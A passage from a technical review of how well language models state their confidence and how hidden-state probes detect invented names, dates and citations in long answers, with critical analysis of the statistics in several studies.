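Small models aren't always this bad at stating confidence. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), earlier small models from three of the same four families rated their confidence in the claims in biographies they had written. The ratings distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.711 for Llama, 0.650 for Mistral and 0.642 for Qwen.

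The questions may also have produced some genuine inversion. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up a model's confidence in its main answer and in ten alternatives the model had made up. The total was higher for questions the model got wrong, which suggests that an unsure model tends to accept whatever claim it is shown. A question about a fictional syndrome contains such a claim.

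A model can make a confident error even when it can answer a direct question about the relevant fact correctly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description that included one decisive detail. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors remained when the model had correctly answered separate questions about the facts. In one example, a model may choose Einstein over Fermi although the physicist described did not formulate special relativity.

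Mason and Anand also prove that no model can be honest in every case if its reply depends only on the question. For example, a question might ask about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. An honest model answers correctly with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the study exists, and declines with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if it doesn't. A model that behaves identically in both cases would have to meet both requirements, which is impossible when $\epsilon<0.5$ because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. The proof is valid, but its assumption doesn't fit real models well. A model's reply also depends on its weights, which depend on training data that could mention the study only if it exists.

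### The same answer, asked about differently

Meyer and colleagues also kept the 99 trivia answers fixed and reworded the self-check. One prompt asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was right, and another asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from one. Scores differed from those in the first self-check by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

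Rewording would change the verdict on at least one entry in a list of ten 34–61% of the time, assuming each entry had the same chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. The effect on ranking quality differed between models. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927.

Some of this movement may be ordinary variation between replies. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked models to rate themselves repeatedly on the same question. For Claude, the standard deviation of these ratings averaged 0.021 on one set of exam questions and 0.127 on another. Meyer and colleagues ran DeepSeek's self-checks at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so its shifts probably reflect the wording. Sonnet's interface didn't allow that setting, so its shifts may include some ordinary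 variation. Meyer and colleagues didn't reword the request for confidence given with the answer, so that confidence could be more or less sensitive to wording than the self-checks are.

### Early measurements on single claims

The 2024 atomic calibration study measured calibration separately for whole responses and for the individual claims in them. If half the claims in a biography are true, and the model gives a confidence of 0.1 to each true claim and 0.9 to each false one, its average confidence of 0.5 matches its accuracy of 50%. The biography as a whole then looks perfectly calibrated, although every score is badly wrong. In tests of seven open models, calibration was generally worse for individual claims than for whole responses.

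The study compared several ways of scoring a claim. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions covering 38 topics:

| Method | Biographies: AUROC | Biographies: calibration error | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rating from 0 to 10 | 0.711 | 0.268 | 0.669 | 0.035 |
| P(True), each claim alone | 0.745 | 0.326 | 0.698 | 0.143 |
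| Share of repeated answers that support the claim | 0.831 | 0.100 | 0.773 | 0.085 |

On LongFact, the stated rating had the lowest calibration error of the three but was the worst at ranking, so here too calibration was a poor guide to discrimination.

Agreement between repeated answers was best here but worst in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test. Their three repetitions allow only four different scores. Also, some of the newer models' few remaining trivia errors were misconceptions that the models repeated every time.

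### LoVeC: a reward for each number

Training can tie stated confidence to facts that somebody has checked. Mason and Anand's second theorem is that training can't teach honesty about claims that would take the supervisor too many resources to verify. The theorem doesn't rule out training on claims the supervisor can check. Two recent methods, LoVeC and CURE, train on such claims by comparing them with retrieved evidence.

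Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, trained models to end every sentence with a confidence from 0 to 10. During training, a fact-checking model rates each sentence from 0 to 10 using search results. Dividing both numbers by ten gives a confidence $p_i$ and a factuality rating $f_i$ for each of the $n$ sentences. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{f_i\log p_i+(1-f_i)\log(1-p_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

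where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ are scaling constants. As with the Brier score, the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right, but the logarithm makes certainty much riskier. With the published constants and $\lambda=1$, a completely false sentence earns 0.98 if the model tags it 1, 0.90 if it tags it 5, 0.67 if it tags it 9, and −1 if it tags it 10. (The published code then stretches the rewards and adds a small bonus for factual accuracy.)

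Zhang and colleagues used this reward in GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. Both outputs in each pair contained the same sentences, but the preferred one had the fact-checker's ratings as its confidence scores, while the rejected one had random wrong numbers.

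Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 5,600 descriptions of people, places and other subjects, then had it tag each sentence of fixed biographies with its confidence. The rank correlation between confidence and factuality was 0.647 with GRPO and 0.656 with DPO, compared with 0.108 for the untrained model. Calibration error fell from 0.253 to 0.042 with GRPO and 0.073 with DPO. LUQ, which compares repeated answers, had a correlation of 0.638 but took about 20 times as long in a speed test. Training hardly changed the factuality of the model's own text, which averaged 0.72 before training and 0.73–0.74 afterwards.

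The baseline may exaggerate the gain from training. In the atomic calibration study, the same untrained model rated claims one at a time, and its average rating per biography had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the biography's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report corresponding correlations of 0.227 before training and 0.772–0.783 after. The two studies covered different people and rated different units, but a better prompt might have achieved much of the gain without training.

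A model can also learn to state how consistent its answers are instead of how likely they are to be true. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also puts a score after each sentence, but rewards the model when that score matches the consistency of its own candidate answers, whether or not they are correct. That rule would reward a confidence near 1 for the errors that DeepSeek repeated every time.

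### CURE: reasoning claim by claim

In Liu and Wang's method, CURE, the model first reasons in prose about what it might say and how sure it is. It then lists separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In their example, the model writes that it can't verify a date and gives the claim 0.3. It then writes the final answer from the claims that pass a threshold.

Training has four steps:

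1. The model learns the format from examples in which another model has corrected the confidence scores. Supported claims get more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5, and unsupported ones a score near 0.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the preceding reasoning.
3. DPO compares two versions of the same output. The claims are identical, but the preferred version has corrected confidence scores and corrected reasoning about them.
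4. GRPO rewards accurate claims. The update leaves out the tokens that express confidence, so that this step doesn't undo the previous one.

In the last step, the reward is the sum of $z_k-\epsilon$ over all claims, with $\epsilon=0.6$. A true claim therefore adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

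The AUROC changed as follows for Llama 3.1 8B. Each row adds a step to the previous ones:

| Stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| Format examples | 0.563 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Relevant, checkable claims | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.618 |
| Confidence correction | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

The first row uses token probabilities because the original model's answers included no stated confidence, so the table doesn't compare stated confidence before and after training. The clearest evidence that training improved stated confidence is that the third step raised the AUROC on all three test sets. For biographies, the final model ranked claims slightly worse than the original model's token probabilities did, although the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%.

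Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration at the same time. The model then gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9, and the AUROC stayed between 0.608 and 0.621. With roughly 84% of claims correct, giving every claim a confidence of 0.95 yields a Brier score of 0.146, hardly worse than the 0.134 from giving every claim 0.84. This penalty for overconfidence is tiny compared with the full point the model gains by replacing a false claim with a true one.

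### Calibration without retraining

Abbasli and colleagues tried to get calibrated claim scores from models they couldn't retrain. Their method splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words and combines two signals for each:

$$p_i=\alpha\,\text{freq}(c_i)+(1-\alpha)\,\text{ver}(c_i)$$

The first signal is how often the claim appears in repeated answers. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the second signal is the confidence the model states in words, where "somewhat high" counts as 0.65. For open models, it is the average token probability. The researchers choose the weight $\alpha$ on separate data where they can, then rescale the scores.

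| Test | Measure | Claim-level method | Simpler baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trivia | Calibration error | 0.006 | 0.096, rescaled token probability |
| GPT-4o, trivia | AUROC | 0.623 | 0.765, token probability |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | Calibration error | 0.200 | 0.046, token probability |
| GPT-4o, common misconceptions | Calibration error | 0.412 | 0.118, rescaled token probability |

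The method's best calibration result used only agreement between answers ($\alpha=1$), so it is not evidence that stated confidence is well calibrated. The poor result on misconceptions came from using only confidence stated in words ($\alpha=0$).

Abbasli and colleagues attribute that failure to GPT-4o's confidence in false claims, but their other figures suggest a different cause. They also report the error rate among kept responses, averaged over all levels of coverage, which was only 0.002 for GPT-4o. If exactly one of the roughly 408 test responses counted as wrong, this average would be about

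$$\frac{\ln(1/\text{AUROC})}{408}$$

because the error rate stays at zero until that response enters the kept set. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.370 gives 0.0024. The formula also reproduces the published figures for Llama, Mistral and Qwen to within rounding, though not the one for DeepSeek-R1. If nearly every response counted as correct, a calibration error of 0.412 means that average confidence was about 0.59, which is far too low.

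The apparent independent support for Mason and Anand has the same problem. On the misconception questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.161 for Llama and 0.246 for GPT-4o, but these values depend on one or a few wrong responses, so they can't show that confidence is inverted.

### The item or the topic

A trained model might give low confidence scores to everything it writes about obscure people, which would raise its pooled AUROC but not its within-answer AUROC. LoVeC's confidence does vary with the subject. With GRPO, its rank correlation with factuality on biographies was 0.647 for sentences and 0.772 for whole passages. Averaging over a passage also removes noise, so the difference doesn't show that the model ignores differences between sentences.

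The sentence-level correlation can't rule out the topic explanation either, because it pools sentences from all biographies. If a share $b$ of the variation in factuality lies between biographies, a model that gave every sentence its biography's average factuality would reach an ordinary correlation of $\sqrt b$. With $b=0.42$, that is 0.65, about the same as LoVeC's, even though such scores couldn't distinguish true sentences from false ones within a biography.

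When Zhang and colleagues hid the scores of earlier sentences from the model, the correlation on their main test set fell from 0.570 to 0.430 for the GRPO version. They suggest that earlier scores serve as an anchor and help the model concentrate on the current sentence. The model could equally be using the earlier scores as a sign of how well it knows the subject. Or it may do worse without the scores because it was trained on text that includes them.

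Two sample outputs do show confidence scores differing within an answer. In a paragraph about stiff person syndrome, LoVeC gave 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the condition and 2 to the false claim that antibiotics treat it. The other four sentences got 7 to 9. In a paragraph about the US Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the false sentences got 8 and 5 and the true ones 9 or 10. The within-answer AUROC is 1 in both cases, although a threshold of 8 would keep one of the false legal claims. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the scores separate true sentences from false ones.

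CURE's results are also pooled, which could hide an improvement on biographies. Token probabilities may have scored well there because they were lower for obscure people, about whom the original model made more false claims. If training removed many of those claims, differences in fame would contribute less to the AUROC. The final model could then rank claims within a biography better even though its pooled score is slightly lower.

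Trained confidence may also partly reflect a claim's position in the answer. In the atomic calibration study, when models judged their own claims, their confidence tended to fall over the course of an answer, as accuracy does. Researchers could check for this by grouping LoVeC's or CURE's existing scores by answer and comparing them with a score based only on position, but neither paper reports this comparison.

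The best evidence that stated confidence reflects more than difficulty comes from a different kind of task, in which the model rates a whole attempt rather than several items in the same answer. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared correct and incorrect attempts at equally difficult problems, using four models and nine benchmarks, and found that stated confidence distinguished them with an average AUROC of 0.74.

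## Hidden-state probes that score each name, date and citation

A model's hidden states may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Obeso and colleagues looked for such information by training probes on the hidden states of five open models as the models processed long answers full of names, dates and citations. A probe can score every token as the model writes it, with no further queries and almost no extra computation.

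### Prompts and labels

The answers came from two sets of prompts. LongFact has 2,280 requests for facts, and LongFact++, which the researchers wrote, has about ten times as many. Most of the new prompts are questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The set also includes 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 research questions that ask for references throughout the text, and 500 questions about landmark US court cases. Every prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible, which probably produced more invented details than an ordinary question would.

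Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities using web search. It was instructed to judge each one in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counts as false, and the labels cover erroneous items as well as fabricated ones. Half of the extracted entities are at most 5 tokens long, and about a tenth are longer than 13. Some of the long ones are whole phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", in which the organisation is real but the claim may be false.

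### From token scores to entity scores

The probe is the linear classifier described in the background, except that it scores every token. A high score $p_i$ means that token $i$ looks invented. The probe reads hidden states from a layer 95% of the way through the model (layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B).

A label covers a whole entity, but the error may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and training the probe to give "born" a high score would make it flag ordinary words. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

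$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_{i\in T}w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_{s\in S}\text{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ is the set of entities, and $y$ is 1 for invented and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\text{BCE}(y,p)=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$ is near 0 when $p$ is close to $y$ and very large when $p$ is close to the opposite value. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entity tokens. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from comparing every token with its own target to counting only the highest-scoring token in each entity.

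Suppose an invented entity has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Without the weights, the token-by-token penalty is 4.71, but the penalty on the maximum is only 0.11. If the entity were real, the penalty on the maximum would be 2.30. One high-scoring token is therefore enough to mark an entity as invented, so every token of a real entity has to score low.

In testing, too, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. This could make long real entities, such as full citations, more likely to be wrongly flagged as invented. If each token of a real entity had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold, a 5-token entity would cross it 10% of the time and a 13-token entity 23% of the time. Training on the maximum should counteract this. The probes did about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other types of entity, but Obeso and colleagues don't break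 the results down by length.

### Results on long answers

For Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, written by all five models. They also tried adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that they inserted into the layers below the probe and trained along with it. The hit rates below are for a threshold that flags 10% of real entities:

| Method | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: hit rate | Medical answers: AUROC | Trivia: AUROC |
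|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The training data included no prompts from the medical set, so the probes work beyond the prompts they were trained on. The trivia results probably overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

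The linear probe's score of 0.87 is better evidence of what an ordinary model's hidden states contain, because adapters change those states to make detection easier. Adapters can also change the model's answers. With unrestricted adapters, Llama-3.1-8B's answers won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original model's answers. A penalty for changing the next-token probabilities raised the win rate to 52.8% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

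The comparison favours the probes because they learn from labelled examples, while entropy needs none. But labels helped much less when the models had to judge their answers in words. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether particular sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81–0.89 for trivia but only 0.58–0.68 for long answers, and fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences raised it only slightly. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the test used sentences instead of entities. Still, they suggest that the hidden states contain information about errors that is mostly missing from the models' yes/no answers.

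All these AUROCs are pooled across answers. If the 1,000 answers in the LongFact test all had the same mix of real and invented entities, only 0.1% of the pairs of one real and one invented entity would come from the same answer, so the scores barely measure how well the probe ranks entities within one answer. Obeso and colleagues train the probe on a separate label for each entity, which should teach it to tell neighbouring entities apart, but they don't report how well it does this.

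### Why semantic entropy weakens on long text

To calculate semantic entropy, the software samples several answers to a question, and another model groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If a share $p(c)$ of the answers falls in group $c$, then

$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

$H$ is 0.33 if nine of ten answers agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. This measure suits trivia, where different answers can't all be right.

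To apply the method to an entity in a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before the entity and sampled ten continuations, each at most twice as long as the entity. The method works less well here than on trivia. They didn't test why, but there are two likely reasons.

One problem, which also affects repeated lists, is that many continuations may be true. After "3." in a list of papers, ten continuations could name ten different real papers, so a real entry would get the maximum score of 2.30. Token entropy has the same weakness, which may be why both measures score 0.71.

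The earlier text may also already contain the invention. GPT-4 attributed an invented textbook title to Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions. If all ten continuations of that title also named them, the invented authorship would get a score of 0. This is consistent with Chakrabarti's finding that semantic entropy is lower for an unsupported claim that directly follows another.

### How much the labels can support

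The labeller's errors limit what we can conclude from these results. In the test with planted errors, Claude correctly labelled every altered entity it extracted, but it missed 19.4% of the errors because it failed to extract them. Such entities drop out of the evaluation, because only extracted entities get a score. Claude also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities, and such false alarms stay in the evaluation and count as inventions.

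If those false alarms occurred at random, the published scores would be hard to explain. Suppose an answer has 50 extracted entities, 10 of them false. The labeller would mark those 10 as false, along with about 6 of the 40 real ones. A perfect detector scored against these labels would get an AUROC of only 0.81. For it to reach 0.90, about 40% of the entities would have to be false.

Perhaps the models do invent that much, or perhaps Claude makes fewer mistakes on their answers than in the planted-error test. A less welcome possibility is that the probe and Claude both mark the same real entities as invented, such as obscure ones with little coverage online. Claude labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could learn to reproduce its labelling mistakes. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests whether text agrees with supplied documents, also acknowledges that when training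 and test data are labelled by the same convention, a good test score may partly reflect that convention.

Two checks offer some support for the labels. A person who did their own web searches agreed with 84% of 50 labels. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes scored about 0.01 higher than with the original labels. Opus is closely related to Sonnet, though, so the two may label in similar ways.

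### Transfer between tasks and models

Labelling trivia answers is much cheaper than labelling long text, so Obeso and colleagues tested whether linear probes trained on trivia would work well enough on long answers. These probes scored about 0.10 lower there than probes trained on long answers, and training on more trivia didn't close the gap. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on trivia. Results from short questions may therefore overstate how well a probe works on lists and reports.

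The linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B was trained on entities, but it also separated correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, a task that involves no entities, with an AUROC of 0.86.

The researchers also had each model read the other models' answers and ran its adapter probe on the resulting hidden states. The AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on the model's own answers, so most of the signal is available to any model that reads the text, even if it didn't write it. A small open model could therefore check a closed model's output, though it would have to process the text again.

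The reading model's knowledge seems to matter, since probes on larger models did better regardless of where the text came from. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) found hardly any effect of model size, with scores varying by only 2.3 percentage points across an eighteen-fold range of sizes. But its main test used answers based on supplied documents, so the reading model could compare the text with the source and had less need to recall facts.

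### What a flag is worth

An AUROC of 0.90 does not show how many of the flags a reader sees are right. In a constructed example with round figures close to those of the adapter probe, suppose an answer has 50 entities, 10 of them invented, and the probe has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. It catches 7 inventions, misses 3 and flags 4 real entities, so 64% of its 11 flags are right. Among the 39 entities without a flag, 8% are invented, compared with 20% of all 50.

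The value of a flag depends heavily on how common inventions are. If a share $\pi$ of the entities is invented, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table gives expected numbers for the same probe:

| Invented, out of 50 | Caught | Missed | Real entities flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 88% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 64% |
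| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 23% |

For a careful model that invents 2 entities in 50, more than three quarters of the probe's flags would be wrong, even though the probe is no worse at telling real entities from invented ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more inventions. Software that stops an answer as soon as one token crosses the threshold needs an even lower false alarm rate.

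*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports how a similar detector performed on live text. The text came from Gemma-3-12B, a Google model whose answers to LongFact-style prompts contained about 64 checkable entities each. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 when the labeller marked where each entity began and ended. Live text has no such marks, so a separate probe had to find the entities first. The live system also ran on a version of the model that had been trained further, with other probes as a reward. At a fixed threshold, 85% of its flags were right and it caught 56% of the false entities. If a fifth of the 64 entities were false, it would catch about 7, miss about 6 and wrongly flag about 1.

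Obeso and colleagues' scores also assume that the entity boundaries are known, so their probes may lose some accuracy in live use too.

### More complex probes

A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which can also respond to combinations of those numbers. Liang and Wang trained both on Qwen2.5-7B with the same style of entity labels and report an AUROC of 0.95 for the network and 0.90 for the linear probe on LongFact. On medical answers, the linear probe scored slightly higher, at 0.965 compared with 0.955.

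These figures are doubtful. The published AUROC and accuracy are identical to four digits in every row, so at least one of the columns is probably wrong. For the medical answers, the numbers look like accuracy. Together with the published hit rates and shares of correct flags, they imply that 2.9% of tokens are false. A probe that never flagged anything would then be right about 97.1% of tokens, more than either tested probe. For LongFact, the same calculation gives 18% false tokens for one probe and 9% for the other, although both should have had the same test set. The hit rate at a 10% false alarm rate improved only from 68.9% to 70.2%. Liang and Wang score tokens instead of entities, so their results aren't comparable with those of Obeso and colleagues.

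Other researchers found almost no benefit from nonlinear probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear and nonlinear probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found a difference of at most 0.002 in nine combinations.

Lee and colleagues also offer an explanation. They gave models true and false answers from existing datasets to read, and computed the average hidden state for each group, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference between the averages is a direction,

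$$\delta=\mu_{\text{false}}-\mu_{\text{true}}$$

and scoring each answer by $\delta\cdot h$ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. A full linear probe reached 0.952. When the researchers removed the direction $\delta$ from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499, or pure guessing. If the two groups differ mainly in their averages, a straight boundary separates them about as well as a curved one.

However, that direction failed on text the model had written itself, with an AUROC of 0.477 in a small test of 817 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. This may be because the false answers in the datasets differ from the ones a model produces unprompted, so a probe for a model's own entries needs training examples that models wrote. Whether the model read or wrote the text is probably not the cause, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked well on other models' text.

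Probes trained on answers written from memory may also work less well on answers written with search. *FACTUM* (2026) uses internal signals to detect false citations in long answers based on retrieved documents, and its best AUROC was 0.737. In that setting the cited document usually exists, and the detector must judge whether the citation is correct, which is a different task from recognising an invented title.

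### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to detect

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be more convincing. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. They trained models from scratch on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, so they had a complete record of the facts in the training data. Each fact in this database has a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title.

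The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion weights. Each was given a subject and a relation from the training data and had to supply the object. An object that matched no fact in the data counted as a hallucination. Models made fewer errors when they were larger and had gone through the data more times. The best one still got about 5% wrong, or 1.5% when the software always picked the most probable token. For facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half of the time.

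Hron and colleagues then trained detectors on each model's output. Their main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flags that are correct against the share of hallucinations caught at every threshold. This area was smallest for the largest models, and they conclude that a larger model's hallucinations are harder to detect.

This conclusion relies on Hron and colleagues' incorrect statement that the measure doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. The share of flags that are correct falls as errors become rarer, as in the constructed example. With a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, it is 88% when half of the outputs are false and 27% when 5% are. Random flags would score about 0.50 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The larger models had lower error rates, so their detectors would have scored lower even if those detectors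 were equally good at telling true from false. Hron and colleagues note among the study's limitations that the imbalance between true and false outputs strongly affected their detectors. An AUROC for each model would settle the question, but they don't report one.

Studies that do use AUROC mostly find that detection stays level or improves with size, at least when the probe reads the same model that it was trained on:

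- Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.854 on LongFact for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B.
- *DRIFT* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights. Detection stayed level on one set of questions and improved on another.
- Lee and colleagues tested 25 models and found AUROCs of 0.86–0.91 for those with fewer than 2 billion weights and nearly 0.98 for the largest, with 70 billion. These models were reading prepared answers, though, so the result says little about errors of their own.

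In the smallest models, there may be almost nothing for a probe to detect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports peak scores of 0.583 for a model with 160 million weights and 0.668 for one with about 400 million.

In the cross-model test by Obeso and colleagues, every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a small model can't recognise some of the true facts a larger one writes, so its probe mistakes them for inventions. A probe on the larger model has less of this problem because the same model writes and reads the obscure facts. Someone who checks a strong closed model with a small open one should therefore expect more false alarms on little-known items, which are the hardest to verify by other means.

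## Separate error signals for the parts of one reference

Many references are only partly wrong, and a probe that flags a whole reference doesn't show which part is wrong. Chen and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B for lists of 15 computer science references. The model got 40.2% of the titles right but only 13.1% of the author lists, so at least 27.1% of the references had the right title and the wrong authors. Only 8.0% had the right title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier).

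Errors in different fields still tend to occur together. The share of fully correct references is 8.0%, whereas multiplying the five rates would give 0.4% if each field were right or wrong independently.

### Which fields go wrong

The table compares three 2026 studies. Its first column gives equal weight to Chen and colleagues' nine models and uses the lists of 15.

| Field | Chen and colleagues: written from memory | Topaz and colleagues: from memory, real papers with a working identifier only | Rao and Callison-Burch: search on, title and first author given |
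|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 9.0% | 51.7% | 91.1% (first surname), 79.6% (all surnames) |
| Venue | 24.4% | 97.1% | 87.6% |
| Title | 30.1% | Right by selection | 80.6% |
| Year | 31.2% | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| DOI | 23.6% | – | 75.5% |

In tests by Chen and colleagues, every model made the most errors on authors at every list length, usually followed by venue, with title and year about equal. They report that this full order holds for every model and list length, but a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got more venues than titles right in lists of 10 and 15. Error rates in any field varied by less than 4 percentage points across eight citation styles.

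Topaz and colleagues also found author errors in references to real papers, where journal and year were nearly always right, so invented titles are not the only cause. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from counting a whole list of names as one field. If a model gets each of four names right 80% of the time, independently, it gets the full list right 41% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch seem to find the opposite, with authors among the most accurate fields. But their prompt supplied the first author's name, and their main measure checked only that surname. Most of the title errors were small formatting differences. Their results are therefore weak evidence about which fields a model recalls best.

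Of the entries with at least one error, 65.2% had only one or two wrong or missing fields. In only 1.0%, the model had copied three or more fields from a different paper. When the authors were wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, but when the title was wrong, the authors were wrong only 33% of the time.

Qwen2.5-32B got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, which seems odd because a DOI looks like an arbitrary code. This may be because Chen and colleagues' software looked up the DOI first, so a real title with another paper's DOI could count as a correct DOI with a wrong title. Topaz and colleagues describe such a mismatch, in which a model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. A second check with web search probably corrected some of these labels, but any remaining errors would also affect probes trained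 on them.

### A probe for each field

Chen and colleagues then tested whether Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states show which fields are wrong:

1. They wrote each finished reference as plain text, with markers around the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, in that order.
2. They fed this text back into the model and recorded the hidden states at all 64 layers.
3. For each field and layer, they trained a linear probe on the tokens of that field only. Every token was a separate example, labelled with whether the field was right.
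4. They tested the probe on topics outside its training set, with equal numbers of right and wrong examples.

Each probe worked well on its own field. The author probe was best, with an AUROC of 0.935 at layer 46. The title probe peaked at 0.888 in the last layer. The DOI probe stayed near 0.88 across the layers, and the venue probe stayed near 0.82. The year probe peaked at 0.830 in layer 2 and fell to 0.790 by layer 62.

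Keeping topics separate doesn't fully separate the papers. Two of the 50 topics, "Robustness and adversarial machine learning" and "Vision robustness and adversarial attacks", share many famous papers. The same paper could therefore appear in both training and testing, and a probe could rely on familiar author names instead of a general sign of error.

The researchers also tested each probe on the other four fields. AUROC was 0.81–0.92 on a probe's own field but 0.46–0.59 on the others, close to guessing. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. This is surprising because errors in different fields tend to occur together, and a general signal that the model lacks information about a paper should help predict errors in every field.

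When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, probes again worked well on the fields they were trained on, but they transferred between fields noticeably better than in the earlier test. Strong separation between fields therefore isn't a general property of language models.

### Other explanations for the failed transfer

A probe trained on one field could transfer poorly to another even if the fields share an error signal, because they consist of different kinds of tokens, such as names in author lists and digits in years. A probe trained on names will use whatever separates right names from wrong ones, including patterns that don't apply to years.

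A constructed example shows how much this can matter. If scores for right and wrong fields follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose all fields share an error signal with $d=1$, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 by itself. The author probe combines this signal with patterns specific to names. On years, those patterns add only random noise. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the shared signal, $d$ falls to $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}=0.32$ and the AUROC to 0.59. That is the top of the range Chen and colleagues found, despite a useful shared signal.

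Training one probe on all fields together would test this better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a test across different domains of true and false statements. Joint training found directions in the hidden states that separated true from false in every domain. After removing these shared directions, the researchers still found others that worked in one domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. A model can therefore have both general and specific signals, so a failed transfer between two separately trained probes doesn't rule out a general one.

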